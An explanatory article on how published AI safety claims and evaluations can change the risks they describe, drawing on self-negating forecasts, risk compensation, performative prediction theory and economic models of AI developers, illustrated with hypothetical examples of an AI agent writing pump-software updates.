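# Self-negating forecasts and risk compensation in AI safety assurance

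## How a safety claim can change the risk it describes

Safety assurance is evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use. For artificial intelligence, much of it comes from evaluations, which test what a system can do or how it behaves. People who read the results may add or drop precautions, such as checking a system's work, spending on safety, limiting its use or delaying its release. A claim about a system's risk can therefore change that risk. Two bodies of research bear on this. Sociologists and philosophers have written about self-negating forecasts, which become less accurate because people learn of them and react. Traffic and injury researchers have written about risk compensation, which means taking more risk because something is, or seems, safer.

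A hypothetical case illustrates both self-negating forecasts and risk compensation. A company sells water utilities an AI agent that writes updates for the software running their pumps. One update in 1,000 would do harm if installed. Engineers read each update before installing it and catch 95% of the harmful ones, so one update in 20,000 does damage. An evaluator measures this rate correctly and publishes it. Reassured, the utilities' managers question why engineers spend half the week reading code that is nearly always fine, and cut the hours. The engineers start to skim and catch only half of the harmful updates, so one update in 2,000 now does damage. The agent has not changed, but the risk is ten times what it was because the managers attributed the published rate to the agent alone, when it also depended on the engineers' review.

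A second evaluator starts from the same data. The utilities together install about 7,000 updates a year, so at a rate of one damaging update in 20,000, the chance of at least one within the year is about 30 percent. The evaluator publishes the risk as this yearly figure, and the alarmed managers hire a second team to read every update again. If the second team catches 95 in 100 of the damaging updates the first team missed, one update in 400,000 does damage and the yearly chance falls below 2 percent. No update does damage that year, and a newspaper lists the forecast among its false alarms. If the managers had heard only the first evaluator, the yearly chance would have been about 97 percent.

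### Safety cases, risk compensation and crowding out

Rates like these give little assurance on their own. In industries where failures kill people, developers usually write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and stresses that developers begin it with the design and maintain it until they retire the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) breaks the safety case into claims, arguments and evidence, and adds that the method is harder to apply to AI systems because they keep evolving and behave differently in different contexts.

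The standard definition of a safety case ties its argument to a given application in a given operating environment. That environment includes the engineers who read the updates. Once their managers cut the reading, the safety case no longer describes the environment accurately, even if everything it says about the software is still true. A safety case maintained throughout the system's life should reflect this change, if somebody revises it when the staffing changes as well as when the code does.

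Risk compensation has been studied longest in road safety. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes it as road users' tendency to adapt their behaviour to changes they perceive as improving safety. Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention, said that people "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions. The net effect depends on how much they use up. Suppose the company improves its agent so that only one update in 2,000 would do harm. If the engineers still catch 95 in 100, the damage rate halves to one in 40,000. If they compensate by checking less carefully and catch 92, the rate is one in 25,000, and part of the improvement survives. If they catch 90, the rate returns to its original one in 20,000, and if they catch 80, the utilities suffer damage twice as often as before the agent improved.

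The theories differ on how large an offset to expect. Vrolix explains that the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 model leaves the size open. Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis holds that people compare the risk they feel with the risk they will accept and adjust their behaviour until the two match, which makes the offset almost complete. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes compensation, a pattern of behaviour, from homeostasis, a proposed psychological mechanism that would explain it, so evidence of compensation is not enough to establish homeostasis.

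Better brakes shorten the stopping distance at any given speed, so a driver who then speeds up is using up a real gain in safety, but publishing a rate does not change the pumps. Vrolix describes a model by Klebelsberg in which traffic safety falls when felt safety rises without at least a proportionate rise in actual safety. A reassuring report on an unchanged system is the extreme case, because any relaxation that follows reduces safety with no gain to offset it. If the evaluation led the company to fix faults, there is a gain again. The people who relax need not be foolish. Economists treat the response as trading some safety for other things people want, such as time. The managers in the example misjudged how much safety they had to trade.

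One party's precautions can also lead another to put less effort into safety, which is called crowding out. For example, the company might test its agent less thoroughly after learning that the utilities read every update twice. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a related problem involving a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose AI system, and the specialists who adapt it to particular uses. In the model, a weak safety standard that binds only the specialists can backfire, while suitable standards for both the creator and the specialists yield more safety and better performance than regulating only one of them or neither.

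### The four links

A safety claim changes the risk it describes only if it reaches people, it changes what they believe, their new beliefs change their precautions, and those changed precautions change the outcome.

Any of these steps can fail. If a company keeps an evaluation private, its customers don't see it. A claim can also reach people without affecting their beliefs. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors think the prediction will interest their readers and print reports about it, which raises the number of reports, though none of the editors has formed a view on whether the prediction is true. Older definitions counted this as a self-influencing prediction. Harel excludes it because no one reacted to a belief in its content.

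The third link fails when people already allow for the forecast or have no room to act on it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post on forecasting, gives the example of the footballer Mohamed Salah, who does not stop trying to score just because forecasters expect Liverpool to win. Hedlund's work on road safety suggests when the link should hold. As Vrolix summarises it, people compensate for a safety measure only if they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so. If a regulator fixed the number of reviewing hours, the utilities' managers could cut little, however reassured they felt. The fourth link depends on the system itself. The second team of engineers lowered the risk because it caught errors that the first team had missed. If both teams had missed the same errors, the alarm would have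 cost a good deal of money and hardly changed the risk.

Philosophers have described a similar chain. In a much-used example that Harel quotes from a 1963 article by Buck, an agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and switch land to other crops, so the glut never comes. Buck's conditions for such a prediction include that people believe it and act on it, and that whether it comes true depends on whether it is published. This last condition is too strict for claims about risk, since most of them are probabilities and few flip from true to false. In the probabilistic version that Kopec (2011) proposes in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, it is enough that spreading the prediction changes the probability of the event. Both claims about the pumps meet that test.

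Evidence on the subject is best judged by which links it tests between a safety claim and the resulting change in risk. A survey that finds readers less worried after a good evaluation shows a change in belief, but doesn't test whether behavior changed too. Records of shorter reviewing hours show a change in behavior. Accident counts measure the outcome, but on their own they cannot show that anyone's beliefs contributed to it.

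Measuring a safety claim's effect on risk means comparing what happened with what would have happened had nobody made the claim or acted on it, which no one observes directly. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, ranks experiments as the strongest proof. Placebo researchers, for instance, can give one group of patients a painkiller openly and another group the same drug through a drip without their knowledge. The difference in pain is the effect of belief. Biggs warns that experimental subjects are suspicious and hard to convince, so these results set a lower bound on what belief can do. Harel prefers to compare a theory's predictions over time, which avoids guessing what would have happened otherwise. If the predictions were accurate before people believed them and failed afterwards because people reacted, that is evidence of a self-defeating effect. This method needs a series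 of earlier predictions about the same quantity, which a forecast of a first catastrophe doesn't have. In a fast-moving field, much else will also have changed between predictions.

### Merton's prophecies

The vocabulary goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, whose *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour that the bank is insolvent leads depositors to queue for their savings, the queues frighten other depositors, and within days the bank is insolvent. The prophecy was false at first but caused the behaviour that made it true. Merton thought this happened only in human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. In a footnote he named the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it fails to come true. He called it important but did not discuss it further, referring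 readers to his 1936 article. More than sixty years later, Biggs also set it aside for want of space, remarking that it had attracted little attention. Safety researchers therefore have a much fuller literature on self-fulfilling prophecies than on suicidal ones, the kind that should worry them most when an evaluation is reassuring.

A self-fulfilling forecast, in the broad sense that suits safety claims, is any forecast that becomes more accurate because people learn of it and react, whether or not it was false to begin with. Both alarm and reassurance can be self-fulfilling. In Merton's parable, alarm about a bank caused its collapse. If depositors hear instead that the bank is sound, they leave their money in it, and it stays sound.

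Merton's other example is closer to the politics of AI. Two nations become convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. AI developers could repeat the pattern. Suppose a forecaster announces that some company will have a system able to shut down power grids within a year. One developer shortens its safety tests to avoid coming second, and its rival hears of this and does the same. The dangerous system arrives, perhaps sooner and with less testing than it otherwise would have. Reassurance can have the opposite effect by encouraging restraint, the usual term for holding back a system's capability or deployment. A developer who believes that competitors are showing restraint has less to lose by doing the same, and if enough developers believe this, it will become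 true.

People involved in such a process tend to misread it. Merton complained that the prophet of a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite events as proof that he was right all along. Biggs includes this misunderstanding in his definition, which requires that those involved think their belief reflected the facts when it helped to create them. With self-negating claims, people are prone to the opposite mistake. A manager who takes the quiet year at the utilities as evidence that the alarm was unfounded may dismiss the second team.

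### Warnings, predictions and sleepwalking

Part of the confusion comes from what a forecast assumes about people's response. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, distinguishes a warning, which states what will happen unless people take appropriate action, from a prediction in the pure sense, which states what the speaker would bet on, all things considered. The 30 percent figure for the pumps was a warning, since it assumed that reviewing would go on as before. Had the evaluator thought it nine chances in ten that the managers would hire a second team, the honest prediction would have been between 4 and 5 percent. But managers who read that number might not have hired anyone. (Whether some number would stay correct after people reacted to it, a so-called fixed point, is a mathematical question.)

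Schubert sees a reason for forecasters to blur the difference between predicting disaster and predicting what would happen if nobody acted. Everyone knows that some action will follow, so the conditional prediction has little force, while a flat prediction of disaster has a lot. People may make flat predictions because they prompt action that prevents the disaster. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* similarly suggests that climate scientists sound more dire in popular media than in their papers because they fear that a forecast which allowed for society's response would weaken that response.

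Schubert generalizes from this, arguing that forecasts of disaster too often assume people will sleepwalk into it, an error he calls "sleepwalk bias". His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to avert revolution, predictions of resource shortages, and the Y2K computer-date problem. One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. The other is that people mix up warnings and predictions. If the bias is common, forecasts of human extinction may be too gloomy. Schubert does not conclude that people should relax. "If pessimistic predictions may be self-defeating, so may optimistic predictions," he writes, and a careless reader could take his own essay as an optimistic prediction.

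A reader answered with four disasters that people might have expected somebody to prevent: the First World War, which followed more than a month of diplomatic crisis; Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union while it was still fighting Britain; the sinking of the *Titanic*; and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert replied that he could not tell whether these were meant as cases of sleepwalking or as cases in which forecasters had wrongly expected people to act, and that only the second would be a bias in the opposite direction. He had claimed that sleepwalking is less common than people think, not that it never happens. The reply is fair, but two of the cases are stronger objections than it allows. In the reader's telling, people took the *Titanic*'s shortage of lifeboats as a sign that the ship must be unsinkable, and traders in 2008 felt free to be reckless because they believed the monetary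 authorities had tamed recessions. If that is how people reasoned, reassurance helped to cause both disasters.

Neither list can show how common the bias is, since each side picked its own cases. Another reader proposed checking how a representative sample of predictions and warnings turned out, but conceded that this would be hard. Even a disaster that never happened proves little by itself. When someone cited the absence of nuclear war, a third reader objected that the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse had surprised almost everyone, so it was hardly a case of people foreseeing a danger and avoiding it.

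Schubert's later additions to the essay are more useful than the general claim because they describe when to expect sleepwalking. It is more likely when the catastrophe arrives too fast for anyone to react, when people cannot easily see it coming, when they can see it but have more pressing concerns, when conflict or free-riding hinders action, or when the problem proves technically harder than it first looked. He listed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, as a possible example of a catastrophe that is hard to see coming.

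## Mathematical models of forecasts that alter their own outcome

### Morgenstern's claim and the 1954 replies

The pump evaluator's figure of 30 percent stopped being true once the managers acted on it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that public economic forecasts in general fail in the same way. As Friedman recounts in *Fortune Tellers* (2014), Morgenstern thought the economy too complex for the regular patterns that forecasters looked for. His deeper objection was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". This objection would apply even to a forecaster who understood the economy perfectly.

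A forecaster can revise a figure to allow for people's reaction, but people will then react to the revised figure. Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. Moriarty can work this out too, so perhaps Holmes should go to Dover after all, and the reasoning never ends.

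The mathematical replies came in 1954 from Herbert Simon, who was studying how published polls sway elections, and from Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may, and asked whether a public prediction could change events and still come true. Both papers proved that it could if the outcome has upper and lower limits and responds continuously to the forecast, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

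Suppose another company's agent has a 40 percent chance of causing damage within a year if nobody takes extra precautions. The utilities add precautions in proportion to the published forecast p, so the true risk becomes 0.4 × (1 − 0.8p). If the evaluator publishes 40 percent, the risk falls to about 27 percent. If she publishes 27 percent, the utilities take fewer precautions and the risk is about 31 percent. The forecast that stays right after she publishes it is the fixed point, where the forecast equals the risk it produces. Solving p = 0.4 × (1 − 0.8p) gives p = 0.4 / 1.32, or about 30 percent.

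In this sketch of the example, circles show the risk that follows each published forecast, rounded to the nearest ten percentage points. Slashes show where the risk would equal the forecast, and the X marks where the two lines meet.

```
Risk that follows
100% |                                       /
 90% |                                   /
 80% |                               /
 70% |                           /
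 60% |                       /
 50% |                   /
 40% o   o           /
 30% |       o   X   o
 20% |       /           o   o   o
 10% |   /                           o   o   o
  0% /---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---+
     0%                 50%                 100%
                Published forecast
```

Any continuous reaction must produce such a meeting point. The line of circles starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because a risk cannot be less than zero, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because a risk cannot exceed 100 percent. An unbroken line between the two edges must therefore touch the diagonal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the modern theory, point out that for a single number this is the intermediate value theorem from calculus. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers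 forecasts of several quantities at once.

The theorem does not show that forecasters can find a correct forecast by trial and error. They can in the example, where successive revisions run 40, 27, 31 and 30 percent, and each error is about a third of the one before. The philosopher Roger Buck took this kind of convergence to be the point of the proof, a reading that Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called an "admittedly tempting mistake" in *Reflexive Prediction*. A correct forecast can exist even when revisions move away from it. If the utilities reacted more strongly, so that the risk was 60% − 1.5p and never below zero, 24 percent would be correct. But an evaluator who started at 25 percent and kept revising would publish 22.5, then 26, then 21, then 29, and eventually alternate between zero and 60 percent.

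She would have to solve the equation instead, and for that she needs to know how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that this includes how far they will believe her. If the utilities in the first example were only half convinced and reacted half as strongly, the correct forecast would be about 34 percent instead of 30. He concludes that forecasters may never learn the correct figure even when one exists. (In his own model, where people revise their expectations after each mistake, forecasters can sometimes manage without knowing how far people believe them.)

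Other critics doubt that the theorem's assumptions often hold. One of them, Henshel, suggested that the theorem might be flawless but apply to no cases, according to Harel. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating cases have one or more correct predictions, at least conceptually.

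### Self-fulfilling forecasts can have several right answers

When alarm lowers a risk smoothly, as with the pumps, the reaction line slopes downward and meets the rising diagonal only once. When alarm raises a risk, the lines may meet several times. Suppose AI developers cut their safety testing when they expect a dangerous race. The chance of a serious accident is 10 percent if the published forecast is 30 percent or less, climbs steadily as the forecast rises, and reaches 90 percent if the forecast is 70 percent or more. Forecasts of 10, 50 and 90 percent would each come true.

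Accuracy alone gives an evaluator no reason to publish 10 percent instead of 90, although the developers' customers would care a great deal about which it published. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (June 2026) warns of a related problem, that a predictor scored against what happens could improve its score by choosing among self-fulfilling answers. The paper proposes that such a predictor give a set of values instead of a single number, and proves that a self-consistent set always exists.

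### When people act only above a threshold

A reaction is likely to be smooth when many people respond separately. If a hundred utilities each have their own threshold for hiring more engineers, raising the forecast by a point will prompt only a few of them to hire. A single regulator or company board often makes one yes-or-no decision, which can make the outcome jump.

Suppose that the first set of utilities, where the yearly risk is 30 percent if nobody reacts, now coordinate and pay for extra review only if the published forecast is 20 percent or more. The review cuts the risk to 5 percent. No published forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 20 percent brings no action and is too low for the 30 percent risk that remains, while any forecast of 20 percent or more triggers the review and is too high for the 5 percent risk that results.

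*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a starker version under the name of the "prophet's dilemma". Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Distancing leads to few cases, and its absence leads to many. Every forecast of up to one half is therefore followed by many cases, and every higher one by few. (Forecasting separately for each possible policy is one way out.)

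The evaluator of the pumps can be right on average if she chooses her forecast at random. Suppose she publishes 19 percent with probability q and 20 percent otherwise. In percentage points, her average forecast is 20 − q and the average risk is 30q + 5(1 − q), or 5 + 25q. These are equal when q = 15/26, or about 58 percent, and both averages are then about 19.4 percent. But damage occurs 30 percent of the time when she publishes 19 percent and 5 percent of the time when she publishes 20 percent. Her forecasts are right only when pooled, and anyone who tracked the two separately would find that the risk is higher when she publishes the lower one.

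If she always published 20 percent, the utilities would always pay for the review and the risk would be 5 percent, 15 points below her forecast. The risk would be nearly four times as high if she instead insisted on forecasts that were right on average.

### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers now study these problems as performative prediction, the theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes. Juan Perdomo and colleagues founded the field in 2020. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives two medical examples. In the first, a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital, so staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays well. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will die, so doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies.

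The theory is built on the distribution map, which assigns to each forecasting rule the distribution of data that results when people use that rule. In the threshold example, the map links "always publish 19 percent" to damage in 30 percent of years and "always publish 20 percent" to damage in 5 percent. In the standard version, the same rule always produces the same distribution, whatever happened before. This assumption is optimistic for warnings, since managers who have paid for extra review through several quiet years may stop believing a forecast of 20 percent.

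Write D(f) for the data that result from using rule f, and Err(g, D(f)) for the average error of rule g on those data. There are two standards for a good rule:

- Rule f is *performatively stable* if no rule g makes Err(g, D(f)) smaller than Err(f, D(f)). Given the data that f itself produced, nobody could have done better.
- Rule f is *performatively optimal* if no rule g makes Err(g, D(g)) smaller than Err(f, D(f)). Each rule is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

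In the smooth example, the stable forecast is the fixed point, about 30 percent. The optimal forecast is the one with the lowest average squared error, counting damage as 1 and no damage as 0. It is about 34 percent and produces a risk of 29 percent. This forecast overstates the risk by five points but has a slightly lower error than the stable forecast, because the higher forecast makes damage rarer and the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the world as it already is.

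In the threshold example the differences are larger:

| Published forecast | Average risk | Average squared error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always 19% | 30% | 0.22 |
| 19% about 58% of the time, otherwise 20% | 19% | 0.16 |
| Always 20% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Always 30% | 5% | 0.11 |

Always publishing 20 percent is performatively optimal here, although the forecast is never right. It is also as safe as any other choice in this example, but that need not hold in others. An optimal forecaster benefits from making the outcome predictable, whether that outcome is disaster or safety. If the aim were to minimise damage rather than error, the evaluator in the smooth example should publish 100 percent, which would lower the risk to 8 percent and make her forecast wrong by 92 points.

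Researchers have not settled how forecasters should weigh accuracy against influence. Fybish and Susnjak describe two approaches set out by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who finds neither satisfactory. Forecasters who welcome their influence may let their values shape their models until people stop trusting them. An evaluator who published 100 percent to frighten the utilities, for example, would soon lose people's trust. Forecasters who instead try to cancel out their influence may give up its benefits.

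Stable rules are also easier to find than optimal ones. Repeatedly retraining a model on the data produced by its last version leads to a unique stable point if the error measure is well behaved and people react weakly enough. In the simplest case, forecasting one probability, a one-point change in the forecast must move the risk by less than a point. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, February 2026) explains that a researcher can check whether a rule is stable using only the data that rule produced. To check whether it is optimal, the researcher must know how every other rule would have performed on the data it would have produced. A safety evaluator checking whether a forecast is optimal would therefore have to know how governments would react to a forecast of 80 percent without having published one.

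### Calibrated forecasts for any reaction

Until recently, proofs that forecasters could find stable rules generally assumed that people react smoothly to forecasts. This excluded thresholds, which are common in practice. School counsellors, for example, often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed cut-off. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that forecasters can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, however people react, as long as outcomes stay within fixed limits.

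His standard of calibration requires the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) to be close to zero for every test c in a collection, where x is what the forecaster knows about a case, p is the forecast and y is the outcome. If the only test is the constant 1, the forecasts need only be right on average, which is the condition used in the 1954 papers. Adding tests for particular groups of people, or particular ranges of forecast, makes the standard stricter.

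The method borrows algorithms designed for a forecaster who faces an opponent. In each round the forecaster publishes a prediction, the opponent sees it and picks the outcome, and the forecaster adjusts. The algorithms keep long-run errors small whatever the opponent does, so they also work when people just react to the forecast. After n rounds, the forecaster keeps the rules from all n rounds and picks one at random for each new case. Choosing at random handles thresholds here for the same reason it did with 19 and 20 percent.

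The algorithms Perdomo uses also require tests that vary continuously with the forecast, so no test can give wholly different results for forecasts of 19.99 percent and 20 percent. A mixture of two nearly equal forecasts can therefore pass every test even though both are wrong.

Perdomo also proved that forecasts that pass all such tests can be useless. In his example, the true probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one percentage point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 percent and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but her average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example and no better than guessing. If she forecast either 0 or 100 percent, the outcome would match her forecast 99 times in 100 and her error would be 0.01.

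*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, published in November 2026, points out that even perfectly calibrated forecasts may yield no useful prediction sets, which rule out some outcomes while still including the true one with a stated probability. When outcomes respond too strongly to predictions, no procedure can guarantee sets that are both reliable and informative. For weaker responses, the data needed grow roughly as 1/(1 − L)², where L measures the strength of the response. At L = 0.9, a procedure needs about 100 times as much data as when nobody reacts.

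### Forecasting a single catastrophe

Perdomo's theorem is little help with a single catastrophe, because the forecaster has to publish many forecasts and see what follows each one. One of his bounds, applied to the simplest test, guarantees an average within five percentage points of the truth, with 95 percent confidence, only after about 25,000 rounds. That is a worst-case figure, but even estimating a fixed frequency, with nobody reacting to the forecasts, may take a few hundred observations for the same precision. An evaluator could collect that many observations of minor faults in pump software, but not of the first AI-caused collapse of a national power grid. People might also react differently to forecasts after such a collapse.

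Work on repeated games has the same limitation. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster (2008) designed public predictions that players use to choose their moves. The predictions are frequently close to an equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy, but this requires many rounds of play.

Randomizing the published forecast is also hard to justify when there is only one forecast to make. The pump evaluator would have a 58 percent chance of publishing 19 percent, which would leave the utilities with a 30 percent risk. Otherwise the utilities would face a 5 percent risk. The 19 percent average would not match the actual risk in either case.

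She might try to learn the utilities' reaction from earlier forecasts about other systems. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows why this is difficult. If a forecaster always gives the same prediction for the same features, the data generally cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. An evaluator who always gives the most capable systems the most alarming figures will see outcomes that reflect both the systems' capabilities and people's alarm. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that the two effects can be separated if the predictions contain some randomness, or in some cases if they take only a few distinct values, provided that someone records the predictions along with the outcomes. For safety claims, adding randomness would mean deliberately publishing different risk figures for similar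 systems, which would mislead some of the people who rely on those figures.

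## Economic models of developers who take more risk as AI gets safer

Economists derive how people will react to a claim about risk from what those people want and believe, whereas forecasters have so far had to guess or measure the reaction. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a very simple model of this kind, in which one AI developer makes one decision.

### Why more safety work can lower the chance of survival

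The developer chooses C, which combines how capable its system is and how widely the system is deployed. C = 0 is the highest level that carries no risk of catastrophe. Other people have already chosen S, the amount of safety work. The probability of no catastrophe, which Trammell calls survival, is exp(−C/S), so doubling both C and S leaves it unchanged.

If a catastrophe happens, the developer's payoff is zero. If all goes well, its payoff is C + k, where k is how much better the developer considers life without the AI than the catastrophe. Its expected payoff is therefore

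exp(−C/S) × (C + k).

Increasing C raises the payoff from success at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer raises C until the two rates are equal, which happens at C = S − k. If S is less than k, it does not deploy. Substituting C = S − k into the survival formula gives exp(k/S − 1), which falls as S rises whenever k is positive and the developer deploys.

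Take k = 1. If safety S is 2, the developer chooses capability C = 1 and survival is 61 percent. Suppose safety researchers double S to 4. Leaving C at 1 would raise survival to 78 percent, and doubling C to 2 would keep it at 61 percent, but the developer chooses C = 3, and survival falls to 47 percent. The developer keeps adding capability until its payoff from success has doubled from 2 to 4. One unit of that payoff comes from life without the AI and stays fixed, so the whole increase must come from capability, which rises from 1 to 3.

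The developer's expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89 because it values the extra capability more than the survival it gives up. More safety work would push survival down further, towards 37 percent. If k were zero, survival would be 37 percent however much safety work anyone did, and only a developer who thought life without AI worse than the catastrophe would use some of the benefit to raise survival. Trammell gives aeroplanes as an analogy. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes.

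A law that held C at 1 would produce the 78 percent. The developer's expected payoff would then be 1.56, which is more than before the safety work but less than the developer would like.

### Real safety work and claims about safety

The developer acts on what it believes S to be, while survival depends on what S is. Separating the two shows how differently safety work and safety claims behave, again with k = 1:

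| True S | Believed S | Chosen C | Survival | Developer's expected payoff |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 78% | 1.56 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 22% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |

If the developer believes S is 4 when it is 2, survival falls to 22 percent, and the developer ends up with less than the 1.00 it would have had by not deploying. False reassurance therefore harms everyone in the model, including the developer, whereas real safety work benefits the developer even when it makes a catastrophe more likely.

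A false alarm does less harm in this example. A developer who believes S is 1 does not deploy, so survival is certain, but the developer gives up an expected gain of 0.21. The difference in harm is partly due to the numbers chosen. If the technology were much safer and offered much more, a false alarm would mean giving up a large expected gain.

Outcomes with a deployed system are best when people underrate the safety work. Trammell concludes that, other things equal, researchers should prefer improvements that seem less effective than they are. He acknowledges that this advice is limited, because a developer presumably has to know about a safety technique to use it.

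Exaggeration has the opposite effect. Suppose researchers double S from 2 to 4 but persuade the developer that they have quadrupled it to 8. The developer chooses C = 7, and survival is 17 percent instead of the 47 percent it would have been with accurate information. A developer who always overrates safety by the same factor will take too much risk, but it will respond to new safety work in the same direction as a well-informed developer. Compensation becomes stronger when the developer overrates how much each *addition* to safety helps.

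### How much the developer is holding back

These results assume that more capability is always worth having. Suppose instead that C cannot go above 3, because more capability than that would earn the developer nothing extra. With k still at 1, the developer reaches this limit when S is 4. Beyond that point it can't respond to greater safety by adding capability, so survival rises from 47 percent to 61 percent at S = 6 and 69 percent at S = 8. Safety work therefore lowers survival at first and then raises it, and S has to triple before survival returns to its starting level.

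If the limit were 1, the developer would already be at it when S was 2, so doubling S would raise survival to 78 percent, with no compensation. Compensation can therefore be more than complete only if the developer would rather have no AI than a catastrophe and is holding back a great deal for safety. Trammell's example of heavy restraint is heroin, which people avoid mainly because it is so dangerous. He thinks that if heroin were exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably end up killing more people than alcohol does. He also uses restraint to explain why compensation seems larger in NASCAR racing than in ordinary driving.

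A reader objected that AI developers were not showing "meaningful restraint" and perhaps never would. If they go full steam ahead whatever the danger, nothing remains for them to compensate with, and safety work is simply good. Trammell largely agreed about 2024, when he thought the most advanced systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. He expected this to change once developers could build systems that promised enormous benefits but carried large risks, because they would then have reason to hold back. He added that he did not know whether compensation was a large or small effect for AI. (Whether restraint has since become substantial is a question about developers' conduct.)

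The reader also argued that the restrained world most needs agreement about risk. If most developers are holding back, the one who presses ahead is likely to be whoever most underestimates the danger. Much technical safety research helps people agree about the risk, so it could make this kind of mistake less likely even where it also encourages developers to do more. In the table's terms, such research corrects believed S as well as raising true S. The net effect depends on who misjudged S beforehand and by how much.

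Compensation also takes time, so risk is lower after a safety improvement until the more capable system it encourages arrives. Trammell expects compensation to be partial in most cases, because of this delay and because developers are often near the limit of what they want.

The kind of safety work matters too. In Trammell's formula, raising S makes systems safer at every level of capability. Suppose researchers instead find a technique that doubles S from 2 to 4 for systems with C up to 1 but does nothing for more capable ones. The developer would gain 1.56 by staying at C = 1 and at most 1.21 by going beyond it, so it stays, and the probability of survival rises to 78 percent. This supports Trammell's advice to favour work that does more for the safety of systems people were going to deploy anyway than for the safety of those they were afraid to deploy.

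### Competition between developers

Trammell's developer has no rivals. Robert Trager and four colleagues included rivals in their safety-performance tradeoff model, which they described in a 2022 working paper and the research group Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive tool. In the model, a curve shows the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve so that a company could get the same performance with less risk. But a company that fears losing to a rival may use the breakthrough to raise performance until the risk is as high as before.

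The effect of a safety breakthrough again depends on how much companies already hold back performance for safety. Companies that care little about safety may already operate at the *performance boundary*, where higher performance is prohibitively expensive, in which case a breakthrough reduces risk. Companies that care somewhat more can still compensate by raising performance. Small breakthroughs may not make them any safer, and total safety may rise only once making a system safe is so cheap that they reach the boundary too.

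Modeling Cooperation treats an outright increase in risk as "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Such an increase requires a breakthrough that helps at all levels of performance, as S does in Trammell's formula, and a particular rule for deciding who wins the race. This is a good reason not to put much weight on the fall from 61 to 47 percent as a prediction. It is a weaker reason to doubt large partial compensation, which requires neither assumption.

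Thresholds can make risk compensation sudden. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft on races between states, models two countries competing to be first to use a dangerous technology. Each learns more over time and can deploy the most powerful version it understands, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait. A disaster lowers each country's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a country's payoff by an amount called enmity, set at 0.3 in the main example.

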